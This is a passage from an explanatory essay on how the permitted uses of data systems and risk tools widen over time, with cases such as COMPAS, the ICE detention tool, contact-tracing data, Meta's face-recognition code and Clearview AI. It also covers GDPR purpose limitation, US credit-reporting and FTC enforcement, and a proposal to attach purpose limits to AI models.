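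2. In 2007 the member states' interior ministers asked the European Commission to propose police access for investigations of terrorism and other serious crime. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, objected in 2012 that the Commission hadn't shown a need for it.
3. The European Parliament and the member states changed the law in 2013. Since July 2015 police forces and Europol have been able to search the database, provided they check certain other databases first.
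4. Police access then became a normal part of the system, and lawmakers built on it. A regulation adopted in 2024, which took effect in June 2026, added facial images and lowered the minimum age from 14 to six. It also gave the database a broader role in controlling irregular migration.

Asylum seekers had no say in any of the four steps. Officials and engineers decide the first, the people with the new need start the second, and whoever controls the rule decides the third. Everyday users decide the fourth, mostly without noticing.

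How much warning people get before a permitted use widens depends on the kind of rule that limits it. Changing an EU regulation took six years from the ministers' request and left a public record, whereas an administrator can change a software setting in an afternoon. American prescription databases fall somewhere between the two. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, they began as a tool for prescribers, state laws then opened them to law enforcement, and in many states they now serve criminal investigations.

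### A risk score moves from probation to sentencing

COMPAS is software that rates an offender's risk of committing another crime on a scale of one to ten by comparing the offender with a group of similar people. The company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012.

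In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court ruled on a use of COMPAS that Northpointe hadn't designed it for. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores weren't meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence, and the judge gave them as one reason for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision.

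The use of COMPAS scores widened without any change to the software. The corrections department attached the scores to a report that judges read, a prosecutor relied on them, and a judge agreed. An appeals court had already approved such use in another case in 2015. The supreme court also approved it, but accepted the limits in the report's own warning and added that scores can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. It also required future reports to include written cautions about COMPAS, among them that its makers hadn't developed it for sentencing.

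These limits are hard to enforce. The judge who sentenced Loomis said afterwards that the scores only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. That may well be true, but any judge could say it, and nobody can observe the sentence Loomis would otherwise have received.

The court had reasonable grounds for wanting the scores. Judges had often relied on intuition, and both the American Bar Association and the national conference of chief justices had urged courts to use evidence about reoffending. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, argued that COMPAS was the wrong evidence because judges didn't know which population the software compared defendants with, and using it at sentencing carried a "tremendous risk" of overestimating the danger someone posed. The debate that Koops asks for did take place, but only after judges had started using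 the scores.

Restricting the category of output couldn't have prevented any of this, because the category never changed. The same three-bar chart went to a different reader who could send someone to prison.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers decide whether to detain people who face deportation. The assessment is based on factors such as criminal history and the likelihood that someone will flee. The answers the tool was permitted to give changed, although its purpose stayed the same.

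ICE's tool lost the option to recommend bond in 2015, according to government data described by The Intercept (2020). It could still recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the release option on 5 June 2017, according to an extract published as *Risk assessment as policy*. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed this a year later in a statement published by Defense One (2018), saying the change was meant to bring the process into line with President Trump's executive order on border security. The tool could still refer cases to a supervisor, so Defense One overstated the change when it reported that the tool now always gave the same answer.

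In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) found that officers released people in around 10 per cent of all decisions before the change and around 5 per cent afterwards. Officers didn't become much more willing to go against the tool's detention recommendations, and when they did order release, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

The evidence that the tool caused this is good. The change came suddenly in June, but the executive order dated from January, so a general turn towards stricter enforcement should have shown up earlier or more gradually. Hausman relied on that suddenness to separate the tool's effect from the effect of stricter enforcement in general.

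This restriction withheld the answer that helped the person it concerned, whereas most output restrictions withhold an answer to protect that person. Narrowing what a model may output can therefore cause harm, and anyone judging such a rule needs to know which answers are missing as well as which remain. The change also bypassed the processes through which people would normally contest it, because a software edit didn't require a legislative vote and the public explanation came a year later.

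### France's temporary trial

France's 2023 Olympics law let camera software flag eight kinds of event but not recognise faces. It required an official evaluation of the trial. In early 2025, a committee led by Christian Vigouroux reported that the software was fairly good at detecting people who entered a closed area or vehicles going the wrong way, but much less reliable at detecting fires, falls and abandoned objects.

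The Sénat, the upper house, similarly found in its own review that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the technology permanently or giving it up, and it saw several reasons to continue the trial. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, one member blamed the short time between the 2023 law and the Games, and supported an extension but said an experiment shouldn't go on forever.

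Extending a trial is sensible when there is little evidence, but if good results justify keeping the software and poor results justify testing it for longer, no result will end the trial. Parliament could have avoided this by stating in 2023 what level of performance would count as failure.

Pauget's *Amendement N° 211 (Rect)* proposed extending the trial to 31 December 2027, as an addition to a bill about security on public transport. Deputies adopted it, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, struck it out because it had too little to do with the bill. The original end date, 31 March 2025, had already passed, so the trial had no legal basis until parliament revived it in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

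Within months, the government proposed a security bill, known as Ripost, that would continue the trial until the end of 2030 and let the software cover certain buildings and public places as well as events. Senators voted to add public roads, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale.

On 18 June 2026, however, the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, adopted *Amendement N° CL513*, by two left-wing deputies, K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), which deleted the whole article. A later amendment in the same house was meant to restore it, on the grounds that the software's purposes would stay strictly the same. Parliament passed the law in July with the extension included, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's summary lists algorithmic video among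 the measures that survived.

The exception has also become a model for others. The rapporteur of a bill to allow such software in shops rewrote it to include the Olympics law's safeguards, which still exclude facial recognition. A report of the Assemblée nationale presents the bill as continuing what parliament had done for the Games. The safeguards limit what the software may do, but they also made the bill easier to justify, because its supporters could point to a framework that parliament had already accepted.

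### Contact-tracing data and the police

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments asked people to record whom they met or where they went, and promised to use the data only to trace infections. Singapore's TraceTogether app stored encounters between phones. In June 2020 the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data was purely for contact tracing. In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain it under the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law on investigations. Balakrishnan then disclosed that the police had already sought it in a murder case, and admitted he had overlooked the code when he gave that assurance.

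Singapore could widen the use without changing any rule, because the promise was a minister's statement and an older statute overrode it. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. The law allowed less than the police could do a month earlier, but more than people had been told when they installed the app.

Germany's infection protection law barred the use of contact data for anything other than contact tracing. The Luca app, which recorded visits to bars and restaurants, encrypted its records so that unlocking them required both the venue and the health office. In late 2021, a man died after a fall at a restaurant in Mainz, and police wanted witnesses. According to Luca's operator, the local health office simulated an infection at the restaurant to obtain the data. Police then contacted 21 guests.

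Both key holders cooperated, so the encryption did not prevent access. But when journalists revealed the case in January 2022, prosecutors apologised and accepted that they had lacked a legal basis. The ban did not prevent the misuse, but it immediately settled that the use was not allowed, which made it much harder for the practice to become routine.

### Face-recognition code in Meta's glasses

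Companies can install a capability long before they announce that they will use it. Meta sells camera glasses that work with a phone app called Meta AI. In June 2026 WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the app contained an inactive feature, internally called NameTag, that would tell wearers when the glasses recognised someone. Meta had said publicly that it was still "thinking through" such a feature.

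NameTag would have turned each face into a numerical signature and compared it with signatures stored on the user's phone. WIRED found that the code also provided for cropping and storing unrecognised faces for later processing. Much of this code had been in the app since January, and the app was on more than 50 million phones. An internal memo, reported by *The New York Times* in February, came close to a plan for letting the change go unnoticed. It described launching during a "dynamic political environment", when privacy groups would be busy with other things.

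According to Meta, there was nothing to widen. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company said it was only exploring face recognition. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said that the feature "does not exist", and its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Both sides can be right about the facts, because the code for NameTag was on customers' phones but no customer could switch it on.

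A day after the first report, Meta released a version of the app without the face-recognition software, though a debug menu label and a dead link to a recognised person's profile remained. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited public pressure in *VICTORY*. Meta denied that the timing was related, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. The one-day gap makes the denial hard to believe but doesn't disprove it.

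Meta can also easily reverse the removal by restoring the code in any update. It declined to tell WIRED whether it had already built a database of faces, and didn't say whether it had dropped the project. In October two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the glasses and their effect on users and bystanders. Mangalam (2026) reported in *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* that they gave Meta until 25 November to reply.

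### Restrictions that held

Germany charges lorries a toll on its motorways, and cameras on gantries photograph passing vehicles to check that they have paid. In 2003 a local court ordered the operator to give toll data to investigators. Parliament responded in 2004 by amending the toll law to explicitly ban passing on, using or seizing the data under any other legislation.

The ban survived strong pressure. After a lorry driver killed a car park attendant in 2005, the interior minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted to open the toll data to the police. Between 2008 and 2013 a gunman fired at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways, and the federal police had to set up their own number-plate readers to find him. They might have caught him sooner with the toll records, which the ban kept from them. The ban was still in the statute in 2024.

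Australia wrote a similar clause for its national contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe. *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia* recounts that the government proposed a law after weeks of furious debate and that it took effect in May 2020. The law made unauthorised use or disclosure of the data a serious offence and overrode any other Australian law that would have permitted such use. Western Australia had a separate check-in app, SafeWA, without that protection. Police obtained its data in two investigations, one into the murder of a motorcycle gang leader, before the state passed a ban in June 2021.

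The two Australian apps are the most useful comparison among these cases, because the country, the emergency and the kind of data were much the same. Singapore's case fits the same pattern. Police can use their general powers to demand evidence from any database that lawmakers haven't explicitly exempted. The German toll law and the COVIDSafe law included such exemptions, which a promise about how data will be used doesn't create. One pair of apps is limited evidence, and COVIDSafe's rule wasn't tested for long because the app closed in 2022.

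Courts can also block a new use. According to LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026), France's Constitutional Council struck down a provision on 23 July 2026 that would have let investigators solve old crimes using recreational DNA tests, which people take to learn about their ancestry. Three weeks later the Council upheld most of the Ripost law. A constitutional court can stop only what it finds unconstitutional, so a legislature can still lawfully widen a system's uses in many ways.

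Some limits last for a long time and then are loosened. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it couldn't deport, usually no more than three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, official committees considered extending such powers to other people but decided against it. According to Verfassungsblog, a 2007 law extended them after the attacks in New York, Madrid and London. The government argued that the new powers weren't a significant departure because the old exception already existed, although lawmakers had accepted that exception only because it covered so few people.

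### How often permitted uses widen

These cases can't show how common widening is, because people collect cases that went wrong. A traffic counter that still only counts traffic after ten years rarely makes the news. Suppose researchers know of 30 systems whose uses widened. The rate is half if 60 comparable systems exist and 1 per cent if 3,000 exist, and the 30 cases can't show which total is right.

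Publication counts also don't measure how often function creep happens, because they count warnings about it rather than actual cases. *An investigation of media reports of digital surveillance* found 264 reports from the first year of the pandemic that mentioned the possibility of function creep. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a research review, found 30 sources that raised it, but their discussion was largely speculative and relied on earlier examples, such as the measures that followed the September 2001 attacks.

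Counting known cases also understates how often permitted uses widen, because it misses any widening that nobody notices. Koops's definition suggests that many will go unnoticed. The US Census Bureau's release of names in 1943 came to light only in 2007. Journalists, who look mainly at well-known systems, uncovered both the Luca case and NameTag.

Hausman's study covers all the agency's detention decisions, so its rates have a proper denominator. But it measures the effect of one change, not how many tools undergo such a change. No published study seems to follow a complete set of restricted systems from launch and record what became of each.

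Such a study would be feasible. Researchers could take every camera system in the Dutch Algorithm Register on a given date, record its permitted outputs and uses, and check each one every year, including those that had closed. They would need to follow many systems for many years. If they followed 100 systems for five years and found no widening, the true five-year rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is about 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Five years may also be too short. Sweden's phone-tapping limit had held for more than a quarter of a century by 2000, so a study that ended that year would have missed its later relaxation.

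## Purpose limitation in data protection law and its enforcement

Germany's toll law and Australia's COVIDSafe law each protected one database. European data protection law has a general rule of the same kind, called purpose limitation, which applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data. The rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

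The organisation must decide its purposes by the time it collects the data. It may later use the data for something else if the new purpose is compatible with the original purposes. The organisation judges compatibility itself, and a regulator or court reviews that judgement only if the new use comes to its attention.

### The compatibility test

Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, and organisations may weigh others. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) gives the example of a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels and later uses them to train a model that profiles its customers. Such a model could estimate how much each customer can afford, and the shop could use the estimate to decide who sees a discount.

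- *The link between the purposes.* A courier needs the address but not a guess about the customer's income, so the link is weak.
- *The context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation.* Customers expect the shop to pass their address to a courier. Most would be surprised to learn that it affects the prices they see.
- *The nature of the data.* The GDPR singles out sensitive categories such as health, religion and criminal convictions. An address isn't one of them, so this factor favours the shop.
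- *The consequences for the people concerned.* Some customers will pay more because of where they live.
- *Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.* These protect customers if someone steals the data. But the shop has to connect each estimate to a customer in order to use it, so codes do little to limit the new use itself.

Four of the five factors count against the shop, which would probably need its customers' consent. The result changes if the shop uses the same addresses to forecast how many parcels each district will receive, so it can hire enough vans. That purpose is closely related to delivery, affects no customer individually and doesn't require names. Restricting a system to aggregate outputs can therefore help a new use pass the test.

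The GDPR gives the factors no weights, so careful lawyers can disagree about the same case. Funta and Kohlenz also doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose, because it describes a method and customers learn little from it about what will happen to their data.

### Exceptions for research, statistics and new laws

An organisation can skip the compatibility test if people consent to the new purpose. The GDPR also treats scientific and historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with any original purpose, provided the organisation applies suitable safeguards. A hospital can therefore study old patient records without showing that the patients expected it.

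The exception for statistics has its own output restriction. Recital 162, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, describes the result of statistical work as aggregate data that is not used to support decisions about a particular person. This wording gives less protection against decisions that apply to everyone in a postcode.

Under the last exception, a national or EU law can authorise an incompatible use if that law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests, such as national security, criminal investigation or taxation. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* summarises a dispute over a Swedish register of building workers. The register was kept for tax inspections, but one party to a civil lawsuit wanted it as evidence. The EU's Court of Justice held that a judge may order its disclosure under national law,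 after weighing whether disclosure is necessary and proportionate.

Purpose limitation constrains legislatures much less than companies, because a legislature can permit new uses of data by changing the law. The EU did this when it opened its asylum fingerprint database to the police.

### How the Court of Justice read the test

The leading judgment on compatibility concerned a forgotten copy of a customer database. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the problem but didn't delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, accessed data that Digi held on about 322,000 people.

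The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000). It found breaches of purpose limitation and of storage limitation, which forbids keeping identifiable data longer than its purpose requires. Digi appealed, and a Budapest court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that anything an organisation does with data after collecting it, including copying it, counts as further processing. Compatibility matters only if the purpose has changed. If it has, the five factors require a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and the new use must fit what customers could legitimately expect.

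Digi had collected the data to provide a service, and errors in its database could disrupt that service. The judges therefore saw a specific link between testing and the original purpose, but left the final assessment to the Budapest court. However, the principle of storage limitation forbade keeping the copy once the tests were over. Digi said it had overlooked the copy, but the judges considered this explanation irrelevant.

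Halász reports in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that the Budapest court annulled the finding on purpose limitation in March 2023, and that the authority set a new fine of 80 million forints in June. The authority also took into account that the security flaw had been publicly known for nine years.

According to Halász, the Budapest court thought that satisfying even one of the five factors might be enough. The Court of Justice didn't go that far. On the Budapest court's reading, the shop could profile its customers simply because addresses aren't sensitive data.

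The time limit was more useful than the purpose limit in this case because a regulator could tell from two dates that Digi had kept the copy too long. Judges in two countries had to consider whether testing was compatible with providing a service.

### The American list of permitted purposes

The United States has no general federal rule of purpose limitation, but since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has imposed a strict one on a single industry, the companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and insurers. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* allows them to supply a report "under the following circumstances and no other". The list includes credit, employment, insurance, court orders and the person's own written instructions, as well as a looser entry for a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the person started.

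The Act also creates a record of each purpose. Buyers must identify themselves and certify what they want the report for and that they won't use it for anything else (U.S. Code, 2023). The seller must make a reasonable effort to check these statements before supplying a new buyer. An employer who plans to reject someone because of a report must usually give that person a copy first, so the person learns of the use in time to object.

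The Act's list of purposes is easier to enforce than the GDPR's test, because a purpose is either on the list or not. It is also less flexible, since only Congress can add a purpose. A government agency can still get someone's name, addresses and places of work without a listed purpose. And the Act covers only "consumer reports", a category that depends partly on what buyers do with the information or what the seller expects them to do with it.

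Spokeo, a data broker, tried to stay outside that category. It merged data from hundreds of sources, including social networks, into profiles that could show a person's age range, hobbies, ethnicity and religion. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, alleged that Spokeo marketed these profiles to recruiters from 2008 to 2010 under the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume". It also alleged that the company took no proper steps to verify who its users were or whether their purpose was legal.

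In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to say that it wasn't a consumer reporting agency and that customers couldn't use its profiles for purposes covered by the Act. PIRG's *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement* quotes the complaint, in which the FTC alleged that Spokeo didn't cut off existing customers, including subscribers who might have joined through its page for recruiters, or otherwise make sure that they followed the new terms. Spokeo settled for $800,000 in 2012 without admitting that it had broken the law, so no court ruled on the disclaimer.

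The FTC took the same position in 2013 against Filiquarian, which sold apps for checking criminal records. Its advertisements suggested using the apps to vet new employees, but its disclaimer said they weren't for that. In a post on the settlement, the FTC said that a company with reason to believe customers use its reports for hiring must follow the Act, whatever its disclaimer says. A seller that wants to prevent a use has to check its customers and stop supplying those who break the rule.

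Penalties haven't always prevented a second case. In 2014, Instant Checkmate, which sells background reports, settled charges that included failing to make sure its users had a permissible reason to see the reports. According to Holland & Knight's *The FTC Enforces the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2024), the FTC later took action against Instant Checkmate again, and against TruthFinder, another people-search service. Susan Lyon-Hintze's *FTC Orders Data Brokers to Pay $5.8 million* puts the first penalty at $525,000, about an eleventh of the second.

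### Broken promises and deleted models

In industries without their own privacy laws, the FTC mostly relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can act when a company says it wants data for one purpose and uses it for another, but it punishes the misleading statement rather than the new use itself.

Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target those users. Hunton's *Twitter to pay 150 million to settle allegations of data misuse* reports that this affected more than 140 million users between May 2013 and September 2019. In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about a dollar per affected user. The FTC had a strong case because a 2011 order already forbade Twitter to misrepresent its privacy practices. The case for deception would have been much weaker if Twitter had clearly told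 users about the advertising when it asked for their contact details, even if it had then used them in the same way.

A fine alone lets a company keep whatever it built from the data. The FTC went further in its January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photographs. Everalbum had used faces from those photographs to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses, and had kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement imposed no fine, but it required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs.

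Deleting the models removes much of the benefit of the misuse, including any head start in building a forbidden system. But the order came late. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used no Ever photographs. The FTC also relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted its old models, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a surviving model was derived in any way from a deleted one.

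In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. From 2012 to 2020 the chain had used it in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC also required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models developed from them, and to tell other companies that held them to do the same.

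The Rite Aid ban is the closest of these orders to an output restriction, because it allows cameras to record people but not to identify them. It is based on a finding of unfair treatment, not on a change in the purpose for which data was used. The chain closed its last shops in 2025, so the ban's later years will provide little evidence of whether it would have remained effective.

### European fines, imposed and collected

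Fines in European decisions that cite purpose limitation range from trivial sums to tens of millions of euros. In 2019 the Belgian authority fined a mayor €2,000 for sending election messages to email addresses he had from correspondence about a property. In 2022 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over a secret list of suspected fraudsters that covered more than 270,000 people. Of that, €750,000 was for failing to specify the list's purpose in advance.

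The Italian authority also cited purpose limitation when it fined Clearview AI in 2022. Clearview collects photographs of faces from the web and sells a search service to police forces. People had posted the pictures to share with friends or to find work, not to help strangers identify them. Other authorities relied mainly on Clearview's lack of a legal basis.

| Country | Year of fine | Amount |
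|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview's fines in euros total €95.7 million, and there is no public record of the company paying any of it. Clearview is American and has no offices in the EU, so regulators have little to seize. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") calls the case a test of GDPR enforcement that isn't going well.

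The British fine has been in dispute for more than four years. A tribunal overturned it in 2023 because Clearview served foreign police forces, and a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International argues that serving foreign police doesn't exempt the company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview replies that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour. Such monitoring is one of the things that brings a foreign company under the law. Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, the deletion order threatens the company far more than the fine does.

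A settlement in the United States has restricted Clearview more effectively. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union under Illinois's biometric privacy law, and agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. American courts can enforce this purpose limit because Clearview is on their territory.

Large companies with European offices also pay late. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of them because their EU headquarters are there. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half a per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and appeals delay that confirmation. Google or Meta would eventually have to pay if they lost, whereas Clearview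 may never pay.

### What the counts leave out

The best-known public list of European fines is the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, run by the law firm CMS. By March 2025 it listed more than 2,200 fines worth about €5.6 billion. It groups purpose limitation with accuracy, storage limits and other general principles, so the published totals don't show how many fines were for changes of purpose. Counting every entry that mentions Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't give a reliable number either.

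Such a count would probably miss the €403 million fine that the Irish regulator imposed on Google in September 2026. Google had used people's location to choose advertisements for them, and the regulator thought those people might not have known. Duball's report, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, lists breaches of transparency, lawfulness and fairness, although the conduct sounds like a problem of purpose. A company that hides a new use of personal data usually breaks several rules at once, and the regulator picks the ones that are easiest to prove.

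The count would also include fines for which purpose was a minor issue. The Italian decision against Clearview, for example, cited many other breaches. The count might include findings that were overturned on appeal, as in the Digi case.

Totals are no better, because a few very large fines dominate them. The Irish regulator completed four large inquiries in 2025, with fines of about €530.8 million, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*. TikTok's fine for sending data to China accounts for €530 million of that, leaving under €1 million for the other three inquiries together. The regulator also received 16,160 new cases from individuals that year, so large inquiries cover only a tiny part of what people complain about.

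Even a perfect count of fines wouldn't measure how well the rule works. A country might have few fines because companies comply, because the regulator is reluctant to act, or because many uses of data for new purposes go unnoticed.

### How breaches came to light

A purpose limit can be enforced only if someone outside the organisation can find out that the use has changed. The table shows who first exposed nine of the cases and how long the first decision or settlement then took.

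| Case | First exposed by | Time to first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian mayor | People who received his messages | 7 months |
| Digi | An ethical hacker | 8 months |
| Everalbum | NBC News | 1 year 8 months |
| Spokeo | A complaint by a campaign group | 2 years |
| Clearview | *The New York Times* | 2 years 1 month |
| Dutch tax administration | Dutch news outlets | 2 years 2 months |
| Twitter | Twitter itself | 2 years 7 months |
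| Rite Aid | Reuters | 3 years 5 months |
| Google | Complaints from 2018 | About 8 years |

Journalists exposed four of the nine cases, and a routine inspection by a regulator uncovered none of them. The median delay was just over two years. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show what share of breaches the press finds. Regulators also resolve many matters privately, and an inspection that stops a misuse early may never produce a fine.

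Some of these uses were easy to notice because the mayor's messages arrived in people's inboxes and Spokeo advertised to recruiters on the open web. Computerwoche's *Online data broker Spokeo settles FTC charges for 800 000* quotes the campaign group's complaint that people couldn't find out who had looked at their profiles. A rejected applicant couldn't see that an employer had bought Spokeo's data, even though the group's lawyers could see what the company was selling.

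Other uses leave hardly any trace outside the company. Twitter's users could not tell that an advertiser had found them through a security phone number, and this went on for more than six years. Twitter eventually admitted it and called it unintentional, according to Silicon UK's *Twitter Fined $150 Million For Sharing User Telephone Numbers*. Training a model is even harder to notice, because a shop's customers receive the same parcels whether or not it also uses their addresses for profiling.

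To make changes of purpose visible, the GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about a new purpose before using their data for it, keep records of its processing and be able to demonstrate compliance. These duties help a regulator that already has reason to investigate, but they don't alert anyone to a company that ignores them. A company hiding a new use is also likely to omit it from its records.

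### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The United Kingdom has made it easier to reuse data. Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) amends the British version of the GDPR, and a new annex lists reuses that automatically count as compatible with the original purpose. The British regulator, the ICO, explains in *Principle (b): Purpose limitation* that organisations can rely on this list instead of applying the compatibility test. The list covers purposes such as investigating crime, responding to emergencies, collecting tax and protecting vulnerable people.

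A list makes the law more predictable, and few people would object to a hospital sharing data in an emergency. But the list also lets a restaurant give its visitor records to detectives without breaching purpose limitation, although the restaurant would still need a legal basis, and stricter conditions apply to data it collected with consent. The Act also lets a minister extend the list by regulations, with parliament's approval, so adding permitted uses no longer requires a new Act.

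The European Commission proposed a narrower change in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. Reusing data for research or statistics would count as compatible regardless of the five factors, and the definition of scientific research would expressly include work that also serves a commercial interest. A company could then argue that developing a product from customer data is research. The safeguards for research would still apply, but their effect would depend largely on how strictly regulators interpreted them.

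The EU has also adopted a regulation to speed up cases that involve several countries. From April 2027 regulators will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The Google inquiry took more than six years. The deadlines don't cover court appeals, which account for much of the delay in collecting fines.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to apply the Fair Credit Reporting Act to many more data brokers. Companies that sold information such as people's income or credit history would have had to follow the Act however buyers used the information. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, so a broker's obligations under the Act still depend largely on how it expects buyers to use its data and how they actually use it.

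## Purpose limits written for AI models and their outputs

Data protection law limits what organisations may do with personal data, but a trained model may contain no personal data. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that this gap in the law allows a model to be moved from its intended use to uses that nobody agreed to. They first circulated the paper in January 2024 and published it in a law journal in 2025.

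### A depression detector leaves the hospital

In the main example, psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings so that a university hospital can build a model that detects depression from speech. The researchers anonymise the data and train the model so that its weights reveal nothing about any patient. Because the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, the hospital can then sell the model to an insurer, or to a company that screens job applicants, without asking whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

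The GDPR applies again once the buyer runs the model on an applicant's voice, because the result is personal data about that applicant. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think this helps little, since people who need insurance or a job tend to consent to whatever the application requires. The buyer can also build the detector into a larger model that outputs only an overall risk score. The depression estimate then affects the score but isn't output itself, so a rule against outputting diagnoses wouldn't prevent the harm.

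The example is close to real products. According to *AI models*, heise online's interview with both researchers, one company already offers employers software that recognises depressed applicants by their voice.

The gap is probably narrower than the example suggests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the developer has to show that anyone trying to extract personal data from it is very unlikely to succeed. Regulators can also act against the buyer. In 2022 the Hungarian authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €700,000) under the GDPR for using software that judged customers' emotions from recorded calls. But that fine came after the software had been used on customers, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want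 a limit that applies before a model reaches anyone who might misuse it.

### The proposed limit, step by step

They would attach the purpose to the model itself, whether or not it contains personal data:

1. Before training, the developer states what the model is for, such as medical care.
2. The developer checks that this fits the purpose for which someone collected the training data. Anonymising the data doesn't end this duty, so a company that obtains an anonymised dataset has to find out where it came from.
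3. The developer assesses what else people could do with the model, including uses it doesn't intend.
4. If any of those uses is high-risk, the developer registers the model with an authority, which lists it in a public database.
5. A developer who wants to publish the weights of a registered model waits for the authority's permission. The authority can instead require hosted access, which means that the developer keeps the weights and other people send it queries.
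6. Anyone who later uses, changes or passes on the model has to keep to the stated purpose.

The hospital could still build its detector. It would have to register the model because insurers and recruiters could misuse it, and it couldn't sell the model to them.

The proposal leaves open how close a new purpose must be to the old one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier in one place allow only the purposes for which the data was collected, but elsewhere ask whether a compatible purpose would be enough. They consider the GDPR's compatibility test far too vague and prefer the approach of the European Health Data Space, an EU law on sharing health records. That law lists permitted purposes, such as education and health research, and forbids others, such as deciding on someone's insurance or sending them advertising. Whoever writes such a list has to anticipate the harmful uses.

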